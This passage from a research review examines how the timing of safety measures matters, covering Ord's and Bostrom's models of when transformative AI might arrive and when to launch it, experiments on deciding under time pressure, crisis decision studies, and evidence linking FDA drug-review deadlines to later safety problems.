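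Officials can misuse uncertainty about the date by assuming whichever plausible date they prefer. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Officials can also wait for the uncertainty to disappear, but Ord expects that to happen only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures.

Ord once thought he had no time to write another book before transformative AI arrived. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at about one in five, so a new book would have about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time. He makes a similar point about founding research fields, training students and building careers in government. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses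 it would still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

The same arithmetic applies to hurried work. Suppose a hurried safety plan is ready today, and a careful one would take five years. If the danger has a one in five chance of arriving first, the careful plan is better when the hurried one would be worth less than four-fifths as much. If people can easily replace the hurried plan later, they can adopt it now and keep working on the careful one.

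Ord adds that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. Suppose a five-year project would be worth 10 if it finished in time, giving it an expected value of 8, while immediate work would normally be worth 7. The project would then be the better choice. But if today's shortage of researchers makes immediate work worth 1.3 times as much, its value rises to 9.1, which is more than the project's expected value.

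Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already specialise in AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival. By 2035 there could be different political leaders, leading companies and kinds of AI, so plans designed for today's world may no longer fit. Specialists could also lose influence if they predict arrival in a particular year and it doesn't happen.

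### How long to delay a dangerous technology

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should delay a dangerous technology while they make it safer. He weighs the chance that AI far beyond human ability kills everyone against the chance that it cures ageing and disease. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only the interests of people alive today, so the loss of future generations if humanity dies out doesn't count.

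People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

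People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, launching today carries a risk p₀, which falls by a share g every year. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful one, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the speed of safety progress. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Roughly, they should keep waiting while another year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that they die that year and miss a successful launch. The formula gives these delays:

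| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | about 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | none | 50% |

Very slow safety progress leads to an immediate launch because waiting barely reduces the risk. A 50% risk that falls by 1% a year drops by only half a percentage point in the first year, when about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. Very fast progress also shortens the delay, because the risk soon becomes low. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is neither very slow nor very fast.

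In Bostrom's variations on the model, risk aversion lengthens the best delay, and so does giving less weight to the distant future, unless life after a successful launch would be much better than life now. In most of his cases the best delay is still a few years or less. When he adds safety tests that give imperfect information about the risk, the best plan is a rule for launching or waiting based on the results, which helps only if decision-makers follow it.

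In a more detailed version, the speed of safety progress changes once developers have a system that is ready to launch. Before then, researchers can study only its predecessors, but afterwards they can test the system itself and use it to help their research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it can be worth speeding up development to reach this stage sooner, and in many of his scenarios the best pause once there lasts months or a few years.

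The advice to move quickly depends partly on this burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. It also depends on somebody being able to pause at the end. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead and any lead is only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. The United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle, but faster development would leave negotiators less time to arrange this.

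### How pauses can do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Poorly designed rules may create paperwork without reducing the danger. Developers may move to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security may shift the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. Enforcing a pause may require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary pause may become permanent.

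These harms depend on the kind of pause. A government moratorium carries more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions than a voluntary pause by one company. An international ban with good inspections might avoid the exemptions, but it would be more likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere else.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms and doesn't include them in his calculations, so his list doesn't show that pauses usually backfire. Only some of the harms come from haste. More drafting time might help drafters notice that an exemption is too broad, but it alone wouldn't stop another country from cheating. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

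### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future people. Häggström counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, and much of Bostrom's earlier work was about how much future lives matter. He fears that readers will treat the paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can answer critics by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies. Bostrom states this restriction clearly and presents the person-affecting view as one of several perspectives. But a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily miss how much the paper's conclusions depend on that restriction.

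A small concern for future people changes the results considerably. Suppose, as in a test proposed by one commenter on the paper, that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would accept a delay of almost 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Other commenters point out that many people alive today care about what happens to humanity after they die, so a model that leaves out future people also leaves out something existing people want.

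Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. His stronger objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. A defender of Bostrom could reply that people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, but imposing a new risk on everyone without permission is harder to justify than leaving an existing one in place. Bostrom himself says that the best launch date is earlier for old and sick people than for young and healthy people, so the best date for the average person may be bad for many individuals.

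The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Several commenters worry that AI could leave many people alive in conditions worse than death, for example if a few people used it to dominate everyone else. Including such outcomes in the model would make launching less attractive. Using average life expectancy to decide can also favour a launch that kills most people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. Taken literally, the simple choice between launching now and never launching would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years.

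Critics also say the paper neglects other ways of living longer. Bostrom does calculate what happens if death rates fall before launch, and he accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from 9.4 years to about 15.

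## Experiments and crisis studies on deciding under time pressure

The models of timing assume that a decision-maker chooses equally well at any speed. For about four decades, psychologists and economists have tested whether real people do, usually by giving some volunteers less time than others for the same task. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure made people take more risks in 38.5% of the effects and fewer in 61.5%. The effects differ partly because the studies used different methods. For example, time pressure pushes people towards caution more when they read a description of the odds than when they learn the odds by trial and error. Officials mostly read about a new technology's dangers in reports, so haste might make their rules too strict more often than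 too lax, but the results are too mixed to rely on.

The evidence is more consistent on whether time pressure makes decisions worse than on whether it makes people take more or fewer risks. The review *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* concludes that time pressure generally worsens performance, because people explore fewer options and fall back on habits and rules of thumb.

### Less search and earlier conclusions

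Even a generous time limit can lower accuracy. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* describes an experiment in which participants had unlimited time, 20 minutes or 10 minutes to solve Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. The 10-minute limit lowered accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations compared with unlimited time, so the average person without a limit did better than roughly 72% of those with 10 minutes. The 20-minute limit lowered it by 0.35 standard deviations, although most people could comfortably finish in that time. Participants with 20 minutes may have hurried more than they needed to.

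*How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* reports a medication-choice experiment in which time pressure reduced the odds of a correct decision by 70%. If 80% of unhurried people had chosen correctly, about 55% of hurried people would have. But the researchers counted late answers as incorrect, so part of the drop may come from people who ran out of time.

One reason for these errors is that hurried people look at less information. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* describes a preregistered experiment in which participants decided how to divide money with somebody else. They looked at 2.17 pieces of information on average when they took about two seconds per decision, and 1.39 when time pressure cut this to about one second. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human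 and robot active perception* reports that people typically used four clues without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. They dropped the less informative clues, which is a sensible way to save time if one knows which clues those are, but people who assess a new technology often don't know.

Hurried people also settle on an answer sooner. *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reports three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. Under time pressure, participants relied more on their first impression of a person, on ethnic stereotypes and on a number they had seen before making an estimate. Kruglanski and Freund call this "epistemic freezing", meaning that people stop noticing other explanations and evidence that doesn't fit. The effect was weaker when participants worried about how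 others would judge their answers. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reports three later experiments with similar results. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) presents a theory that separates the tendency to settle on an answer quickly from the tendency to hold on to it. Holding on is the more worrying tendency for safety measures, because a committee that quickly settles on a poor draft can still correct it if its members keep looking for reasons to change it.

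Defaults can have a similar effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) combines four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and four pilot studies. Making the behaviour the experimenters wanted the default led more people to choose it when they had little time, but made little or no difference when they had more. The effect appeared even when participants didn't know their time was limited. A hurried drafter may copy an existing rule for a similar reason, though these experiments didn't involve drafting.

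Fear alone seems to do less damage. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes a University of Melbourne experiment that put 42 people under the kind of stress felt before a job interview. The stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions unless the researchers combined it with time pressure. The sample is small, but the result fits the distinction between urgency and time pressure.

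### Why quick decisions can look better

Comparing fast decisions with slow ones can give the impression that taking longer makes decisions worse. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional chess games. They used a chess program to find the best move in each position and checked whether the player had made it. In games with at least two hours of thinking time, each extra minute a player spent on a move was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentage points in the chance of playing the best move.

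Players think longer when a position seems hard, and they play worse in hard positions, so the link between longer thinking and worse moves doesn't show that thinking harms play. Sunde and colleagues adjusted for several measures of difficulty, but a player's own sense of difficulty doesn't always match a computer's. When they compared moves on which a player had spent equal time, players with more time left on the clock played better. Thirty extra minutes in a long game went with a chance of finding the best move that was about 2.4 percentage points higher. In blitz games, where each player usually has three to ten minutes, one extra minute went with an increase of about 2.2 points. These are correlations, not experimental results, but they show that professionals with a strong incentive to win aren't immune to time pressure.

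The same problem affects comparisons between laws or treaties. If negotiators finish one treaty in six months and another in ten years, the slow treaty probably dealt with a harder issue, so its failure or the quick treaty's success would be weak evidence that speed helps.

### Groups and negotiators

Groups develop most risk-reduction strategies. *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (Karau and Kelly, 2004) reviews research on the attentional focus model, which Karau and Kelly introduced in 1992. According to the model, a group under time pressure concentrates on whatever seems most relevant to the task. At first this helps, because members stop chatting and ignore distractions. With still less time, they begin to miss important things and neglect the social interaction that also helps them coordinate. Karau and Kelly found this inverted-U pattern in their 1992 experiment, in which groups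 performed best under moderate time pressure.

Other researchers haven't always found this curve. *A comparison of the performance of structured and unstructured groups* reports an experiment in which groups worked on a logic problem under three levels of time pressure. The quality of their work differed between all three levels but didn't follow the predicted curve. The idea that every group has an ideal amount of pressure is therefore plausible but not well established.

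How much a group already agrees may matter more. In an experiment in *Group interaction and group decision-making*, each group had to choose a drug. The members together had enough information to identify the right one, but each member's own share favoured the wrong one, so they could succeed only by pooling what they knew. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when members strongly favoured the wrong drug at the start. Groups did better when members could see which facts only they had, because they then shared more of those facts. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) reports that Janice Kelly and Steven Karau found in 1999 that hurried groups unexpectedly tended to solve such a problem.

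A deadline is therefore most dangerous for a committee whose members start with the same view. This is a problem for specialists in a particular risk, who often have similar training and assumptions. They may take their quick agreement as a sign that the answer is obvious.

Time pressure can help in bargaining. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that negotiators under high time pressure conceded and cooperated more, and reached agreement more often. The effect on their strategy was weaker in complex negotiations and when the other side was tough and inflexible, as it often is in arms control.

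Agreements reached under time pressure may be worse, though. In two studies reported in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (De Dreu, 2003), negotiators under time pressure processed information less systematically and relied more on rules of thumb. They also reached fewer integrative agreements, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it and gains on what matters more. Suppose one country cares mostly about keeping inspectors out of its military bases and another mostly about the number of permitted weapons. Hurried negotiators might compromise on both issues, although both countries would be better off if each got its way on the issue it cares about more.

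Deadlock can help negotiators find solutions that serve both sides. In an experiment in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), people deadlocked early more often under low time pressure than under high time pressure, and deadlock led them to look harder for such solutions. A deadline may prevent this search by preventing deadlock.

Many of these experiments involve people who bargain only for themselves. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports that time pressure made such people less competitive, but that its effect was different for negotiators who had to answer to constituents. Diplomats nearly always have to, so the finding that deadlines produce agreement may not apply to them.

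### When time pressure does no harm

Incentives can offset some of the harm from time pressure. *Time is money* (Kocher and Sutter, 2006) reports an experiment with a beauty-contest game, in which players typically pick numbers and try to get closest to two-thirds of the average choice, so each has to predict what the others will do. Players under high time pressure earned less and took longer to converge on the choices that game theory predicts. But when their pay also depended on speed, players under high pressure decided significantly faster without deciding worse. Kocher and Sutter suspect that the chance of higher pay made people concentrate harder (quoted in Decision Science News). That may work for a short game, but staff may not be able to concentrate that hard for a year.

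Evidence from workplaces is more favourable to time pressure, but weaker. Song, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance*, combined 50 samples totalling 15,751 employees. Workers who reported more time pressure were slightly more innovative, with an average correlation of 0.105, which explains about 1% of the variation between people. Correlations in individual samples, corrected for measurement error, ranged from −0.53 to 0.79.

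Song and colleagues argue that pressure helps mainly at medium and high levels, because it pushes people to learn. Their survey of 645 employees found this pattern in learning when supervisors gave useful feedback, but when feedback was poor, workers under high pressure learned less. The employees rated both the pressure they felt and their own innovation, so ambitious people who take on a lot of work could produce the same correlation. The survey also asked about having new ideas, which is different from checking whether a safety measure works.

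A more practical argument for hurrying is that people may get more done in total. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* distinguishes how well people do a task from how much they produce in the available time. Suppose an agency classifies 95% of chemicals correctly when it spends ten hours on each, and 85% when it spends five. In 100 hours, the slower pace produces an average of 9.5 correct classifications and 0.5 errors, while the faster pace produces 17 correct classifications and three errors. The faster pace is better if an unscreened chemical is as dangerous as a wrongly approved one. This argument doesn't apply to someone writing a single treaty, who can't use the time saved to write another.

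### Giving early when the deadline is uncertain

In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a group doesn't know the date of a shared danger.

They used the collective-risk game, in which six players start with 40 units of money each. In every round, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. Each player keeps 20 if they all give 20, but only 4 on average if nobody gives. But a player who gives nothing while the other five fill the fund keeps all 40, so everyone has a reason to let others pay.

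Some groups knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. For others, the experimenters used a virtual die to decide after each round, from the eighth or the sixth onwards, whether the game would end. All players knew that games lasted ten rounds on average. The rules give the following figures:

| Deadline | Chance that the game ends before round 10 | Giving per round needed to be sure of success |
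|---|---|---|
| Exactly round 10 | 0% | 12 |
| Uncertain from round 8 | 56% | 15 |
| Uncertain from round 6 | 59% | 20 |

Groups with a fixed deadline gave about 12 units per round, just enough to finish on time, and eight of the twelve groups succeeded. Groups with an uncertain deadline gave more in the first five rounds, and this increase was larger when the deadline was more uncertain. Groups whose game could end as early as round 8 succeeded about as often as those with a fixed deadline, but groups whose game could end as early as round 6 succeeded less often.

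The lower success rate probably isn't due to uncertainty alone. To be safe by round 6, a group had to give 20 of a possible 24 units per round, so nearly everyone had to give the maximum from the start. With only 15 of these groups, the difference could also easily be chance. In a computer model that Fernández Domingos and colleagues built to explain their results, uncertainty made no significant difference to success.

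When the deadline was uncertain, fewer players gave exactly their fair share of 20, and more gave above or below it. In the successful groups with uncertain deadlines, players tended to give more after others had given more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that not knowing the deadline encourages people to respond early but makes the burden less equal.

Known deadlines may encourage delay. In computer simulations of the game in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, the most common successful strategy was to pay a fair share as late as possible. Several rounds can still help, because players can see whether others are contributing. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) found in another model that having several rounds raised the chance of success when the risk of catastrophe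 was intermediate. Governments that insist on a single firm date for a danger might therefore get less early action than those that admit they don't know the date.

This experiment provides evidence about starting early, not about hurried work. Players know that 120 units will prevent the disaster, so they can't choose a bad measure. With a new technology, people usually don't know how much effort is enough. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of uncertainty reduced cooperation. The players in their own experiment were all university students in Brussels.

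### Presidents in international crises

The case against haste depends on two claims, that time pressure makes people decide less carefully and that careless decisions turn out worse. Laboratory studies mostly support the first. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the second with real decisions.

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises between 1945 and 1975. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, such as a poor search for information, and outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

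Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best-documented of the 19 crises. He argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete, and he questioned their conclusions and the criteria they used to judge the decision-making process. Herek and colleagues defended their work in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

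One wrong score wouldn't overturn a pattern across 19 crises, but if historians had missed important facts about the best-documented crisis, they had probably missed some about the others too. Historians also know how a crisis ended when they write about it, so they are more likely to look for blunders in the meetings that led to a disaster than in those that led to a success. Having separate experts rate the outcomes doesn't remove this hindsight bias from the histories.

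Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, later examined a different set of 31 decisions, made from 1975 to 1993, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. Better handling of information again went with better outcomes, and the way the group was organised was also related to outcomes. Features of the situation had very little effect on either the outcomes or the handling of information. If short deadlines were the main cause of bad crisis decisions, the situation would probably have mattered more.

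*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examines what caused the errors in the same 19 crises. It identifies five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated opinion of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure to agree. Time pressure isn't among them, although Kruglanski and Freund's experiments suggest that it can make people more closed-minded. Governments can establish impartial leadership and methodical procedures years before a crisis, which is another reason to start early. But these studies can't show how much harm haste does, because there are few unhurried crises for comparison.

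### From minutes to months

People who write a law over several months can hire more staff, consult experts and drop less important work, which a laboratory volunteer with ten minutes can't do. Other officials or legislators may also catch their mistakes before the law takes effect. A tight schedule should therefore do less harm than a tight limit in an experiment. But some work takes the same time however many people do it. Companies and citizens need time to read a proposal and reply, so a minister who halves the length of a public consultation will hear fewer objections. The laboratory finding that hurried people look at less information probably applies in such cases.

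*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes a study in which Leslie Perlow and colleagues observed a company for 19 months. Quick decisions helped the company grow at first, but they also created an artificial sense of emergency that made managers feel they had to decide even faster. Eventually the managers ignored valid objections because being quick had become more important than being right. The study covers only one company, without a slower one for comparison, but it shows that a group can get used to hurrying and continue after the reason for it has gone, a danger that short experiments can't detect.

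The effect of time pressure also depends on when it comes. Most volunteers in experiments see their task for the first time when the clock starts. The diplomats who concluded the 1963 nuclear test ban had a short final round, but they could draw on years of earlier talks. Officials who have to regulate an unfamiliar technology in a few weeks are much more like the volunteers.

The experiments also leave out the main reason for hurrying, because in most of them nothing bad happens while the unhurried group thinks. They can show that haste lowers quality, but a government can't use experiments on puzzles, drug choices or bargaining to work out how much harm it would prevent with a hurried measure or with a late one. Drug regulators' deadlines are a closer test because they apply to experts who work on each decision for months.

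## What happens when regulators work to deadlines

Before a company can sell a new drug, a regulator has to decide whether it is safe and effective enough, for which patients and at what dose. These decisions are useful for studying the effects of haste because lawmakers set the deadlines in advance for whole classes of drugs, so officials can't choose a date to suit each case. Mistakes also show up later, when a company withdraws a drug or the regulator adds a warning to its label, so researchers can study outcome quality as well as procedural quality.

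### Review deadlines in the United States

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire staff, and in return the agency works to a timetable. The Act refers to letters that contain the timetable's targets. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) lists 29 targets.

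*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes the FDA's main deadlines for reviewing drugs. By 1997 the FDA had to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. Priority drugs improve significantly on existing treatments or treat diseases that have no satisfactory treatment. A 1997 law cut the standard limit to ten months, with the 90% target taking effect by 2002. Turning a drug down within the time limit also counted toward the target.

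The fee programme expired every five years unless Congress renewed it, and the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its targets. A review counted as late whether it missed the deadline by a day or a year. Reviewers therefore had a strong reason to finish just before the deadline, and much less reason to hurry once it had passed.

After the Act, approvals clustered around the review deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimate that, after the Act, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as high as in month eight. Approvals of standard drugs rose sharply in month twelve when the limit was twelve months,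 and in month ten after the limit changed to ten. Since the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

A deadline doesn't necessarily make anyone hurry. Carpenter and colleagues imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a student's paper. Professors who already take 15 minutes can ignore the rule, but those who usually take an hour have to skip something. The Act may likewise have rushed some drug reviews but not others, so researchers have concentrated on drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline.

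### The dispute over drug safety

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) covers 313 drugs, 97 of which the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of those 97 and in 3% of the comparison group. The 2012 paper extended the work to 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience.

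Both papers report odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the event was equally common in both groups, and a higher figure means it was more common among drugs approved just before a deadline. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the case of the 2012 paper. A boxed warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| Later event | 2008 paper | 2012 paper |
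|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn. If 3% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.9 would imply about 18% for those approved just before a deadline, but the interval runs from about 4% to about 50%. The result for discontinued dosage forms was no longer statistically significant in the 2012 paper. Discontinuation is also the weakest sign of danger, since companies often drop a dosage form because it sells badly.

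The FDA immediately disputed the 2008 findings. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency said its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's and that it couldn't reproduce his numbers. FDA officials Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple (2008) made this challenge in a letter to the journal that had published the study.

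Part of the disagreement seems to be about the comparison group, the drugs that were not approved just before a deadline. In the data that the FDA released in 2008, this group had 226 drugs, of which 2.7% were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 8.4% received new boxed warnings. The 2008 study reported "severe safety problems" in 3% of the group. If that figure included boxed warnings, the FDA found far more safety problems in the group than the study did, which would make drugs approved just before a deadline look less unusual.

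The two sides also described the timing differently. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Yet the FDA's table puts 226 drugs outside the two-month window, possibly because it counts a drug as a deadline approval only if the drug was approved in its first round of review. A company that resubmits a rejected application gets a new deadline, so the FDA may approve the drug just before that date and still count it among the 226.

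Extensions could cause the same problem. A later FDA letter on review goals allows a three-month extension when a company makes a major change to its application. In the 2012 paper's estimates, approvals of priority drugs rise again in month nine, as one would expect if reviewers were also working to extended deadlines. If the comparison group includes hurried approvals, the comparison will understate any harm from hurrying.

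FDA staff also challenged the 2012 paper. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say in *Time Enough for Safety* that the earlier paper had several clear errors in its data and left out obvious factors that could explain its result. After they corrected the data and added those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems.

In 2017 Andreas Schick and other FDA researchers published a further study of more than 200 drugs. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that neither the size of a drug's clinical trials nor how close to the deadline it was approved predicted whether it would get a boxed warning or be withdrawn. The researchers concluded that reviewers may be unable to detect these problems before a drug goes on sale. If so, a longer review wouldn't help much. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received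 new boxed warnings. With so few cases, a study could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

Including the FDA's safety announcements gives more cases. Of 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 were later withdrawn or received a boxed warning or safety announcement. These problems were more common among treatments approved close to a deadline. This supports Carpenter's side, although the events counted are less serious on average.

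Differences between the drugs could also explain the pattern. Reviewers may approve easy drugs early and still be arguing about difficult ones when the deadline arrives. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it, and the 2007 paper found that they had fewer. Late drugs may still be safer for another reason, such as the company using the extra months to fix a fault.

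It is well established that deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Some of the hurried approvals were probably worse, but this is unproven, and the size of any effect is very uncertain.

Comparisons of all drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act are also inconclusive. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills describes a study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, which found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the Act, against 21.2 before. But *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which examined boxed warnings alone, found no statistically significant change. Methods of detecting side effects have improved since 1992, which could raise the later figure. The Act also paid for more reviewers, which may have offset some of the harm from deadlines. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

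### The end of the review

If deadlines lower quality, the damage probably happens late in the review. Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, reviewers settle the dose, the warnings on the label and which patients shouldn't take it. They usually finish the label last. Reviewers who run short of time can therefore approve a useful drug without noticing that the dose is dangerously high for some patients.

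Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by the government's Inspector General, in which FDA staff said they lacked time to review and debate applications. They worried most about the end of the process, when the agency consults outside experts and rushes to complete the label.

The FDA can ask an advisory committee of experts to discuss a drug in public. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with deadlines were significantly less likely to go to a committee than those without. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also seemed less likely to have gone to one, but this difference was significant in only one of the two statistical models. Carpenter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they didn't test whether skipping the committee caused the later safety problems.

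Officials have an incentive to trade thoroughness for speed. A late decision is immediately obvious, and the agency may lose money for it. A bad label may take years to cause visible harm, and even then people may not trace the harm to a rushed review. Even a conscientious reviewer can believe that ten months of work is enough.

### Approvals in December

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

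Official review targets can't easily explain this, because they differ between countries, at 300 days in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan. The FDA reports its output for a financial year that ends in September, so if officials were trying to improve the annual figures, approvals should surge then. American approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, but those in other countries don't. Approvals rise before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break or a new year.

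Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs. The estimate is more precise for Europe (95% interval roughly 6% to 32%) than for the United States (about zero to 51%). The pattern also depended on workload, as each drug approved in the United States in December had about 10% more reports in years when the month's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher. Drugs approved in the United States just before Thanksgiving also had more reports than usual.

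Reports of side effects are a weak measure of safety. Doctors, patients and companies send them in when they suspect a drug has caused harm, but many never report. A safe drug that millions take can collect more reports than a dangerous one that few take. Cohen and colleagues found similar results in the American data after adjusting for how widely people used each drug.

They also tested several other explanations:

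- Regulators might save their hardest cases for December. But December's drugs were no more novel than others, and they hadn't spent longer under review. Adjusting for the disease, the size of the market and priority status didn't remove the difference in side effects.
- Companies might time risky applications so that they fall due in a busy month. But drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more reports than others. The danger went with being approved in December, not with being due then.

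The second test is especially useful because companies can choose when to apply but can't easily control when an official finishes pending work. It doesn't rule out every hidden difference between the drugs, but it makes it unlikely that the results simply reflect companies' choices about when to apply.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is based on 77 December approvals a year in the United States and Europe. An ordinary drug has about 1,200 reports of side effects, so 20% more for each December approval adds roughly 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. The higher figure comes from different assumptions about the same quantities, so the range isn't a confidence interval.

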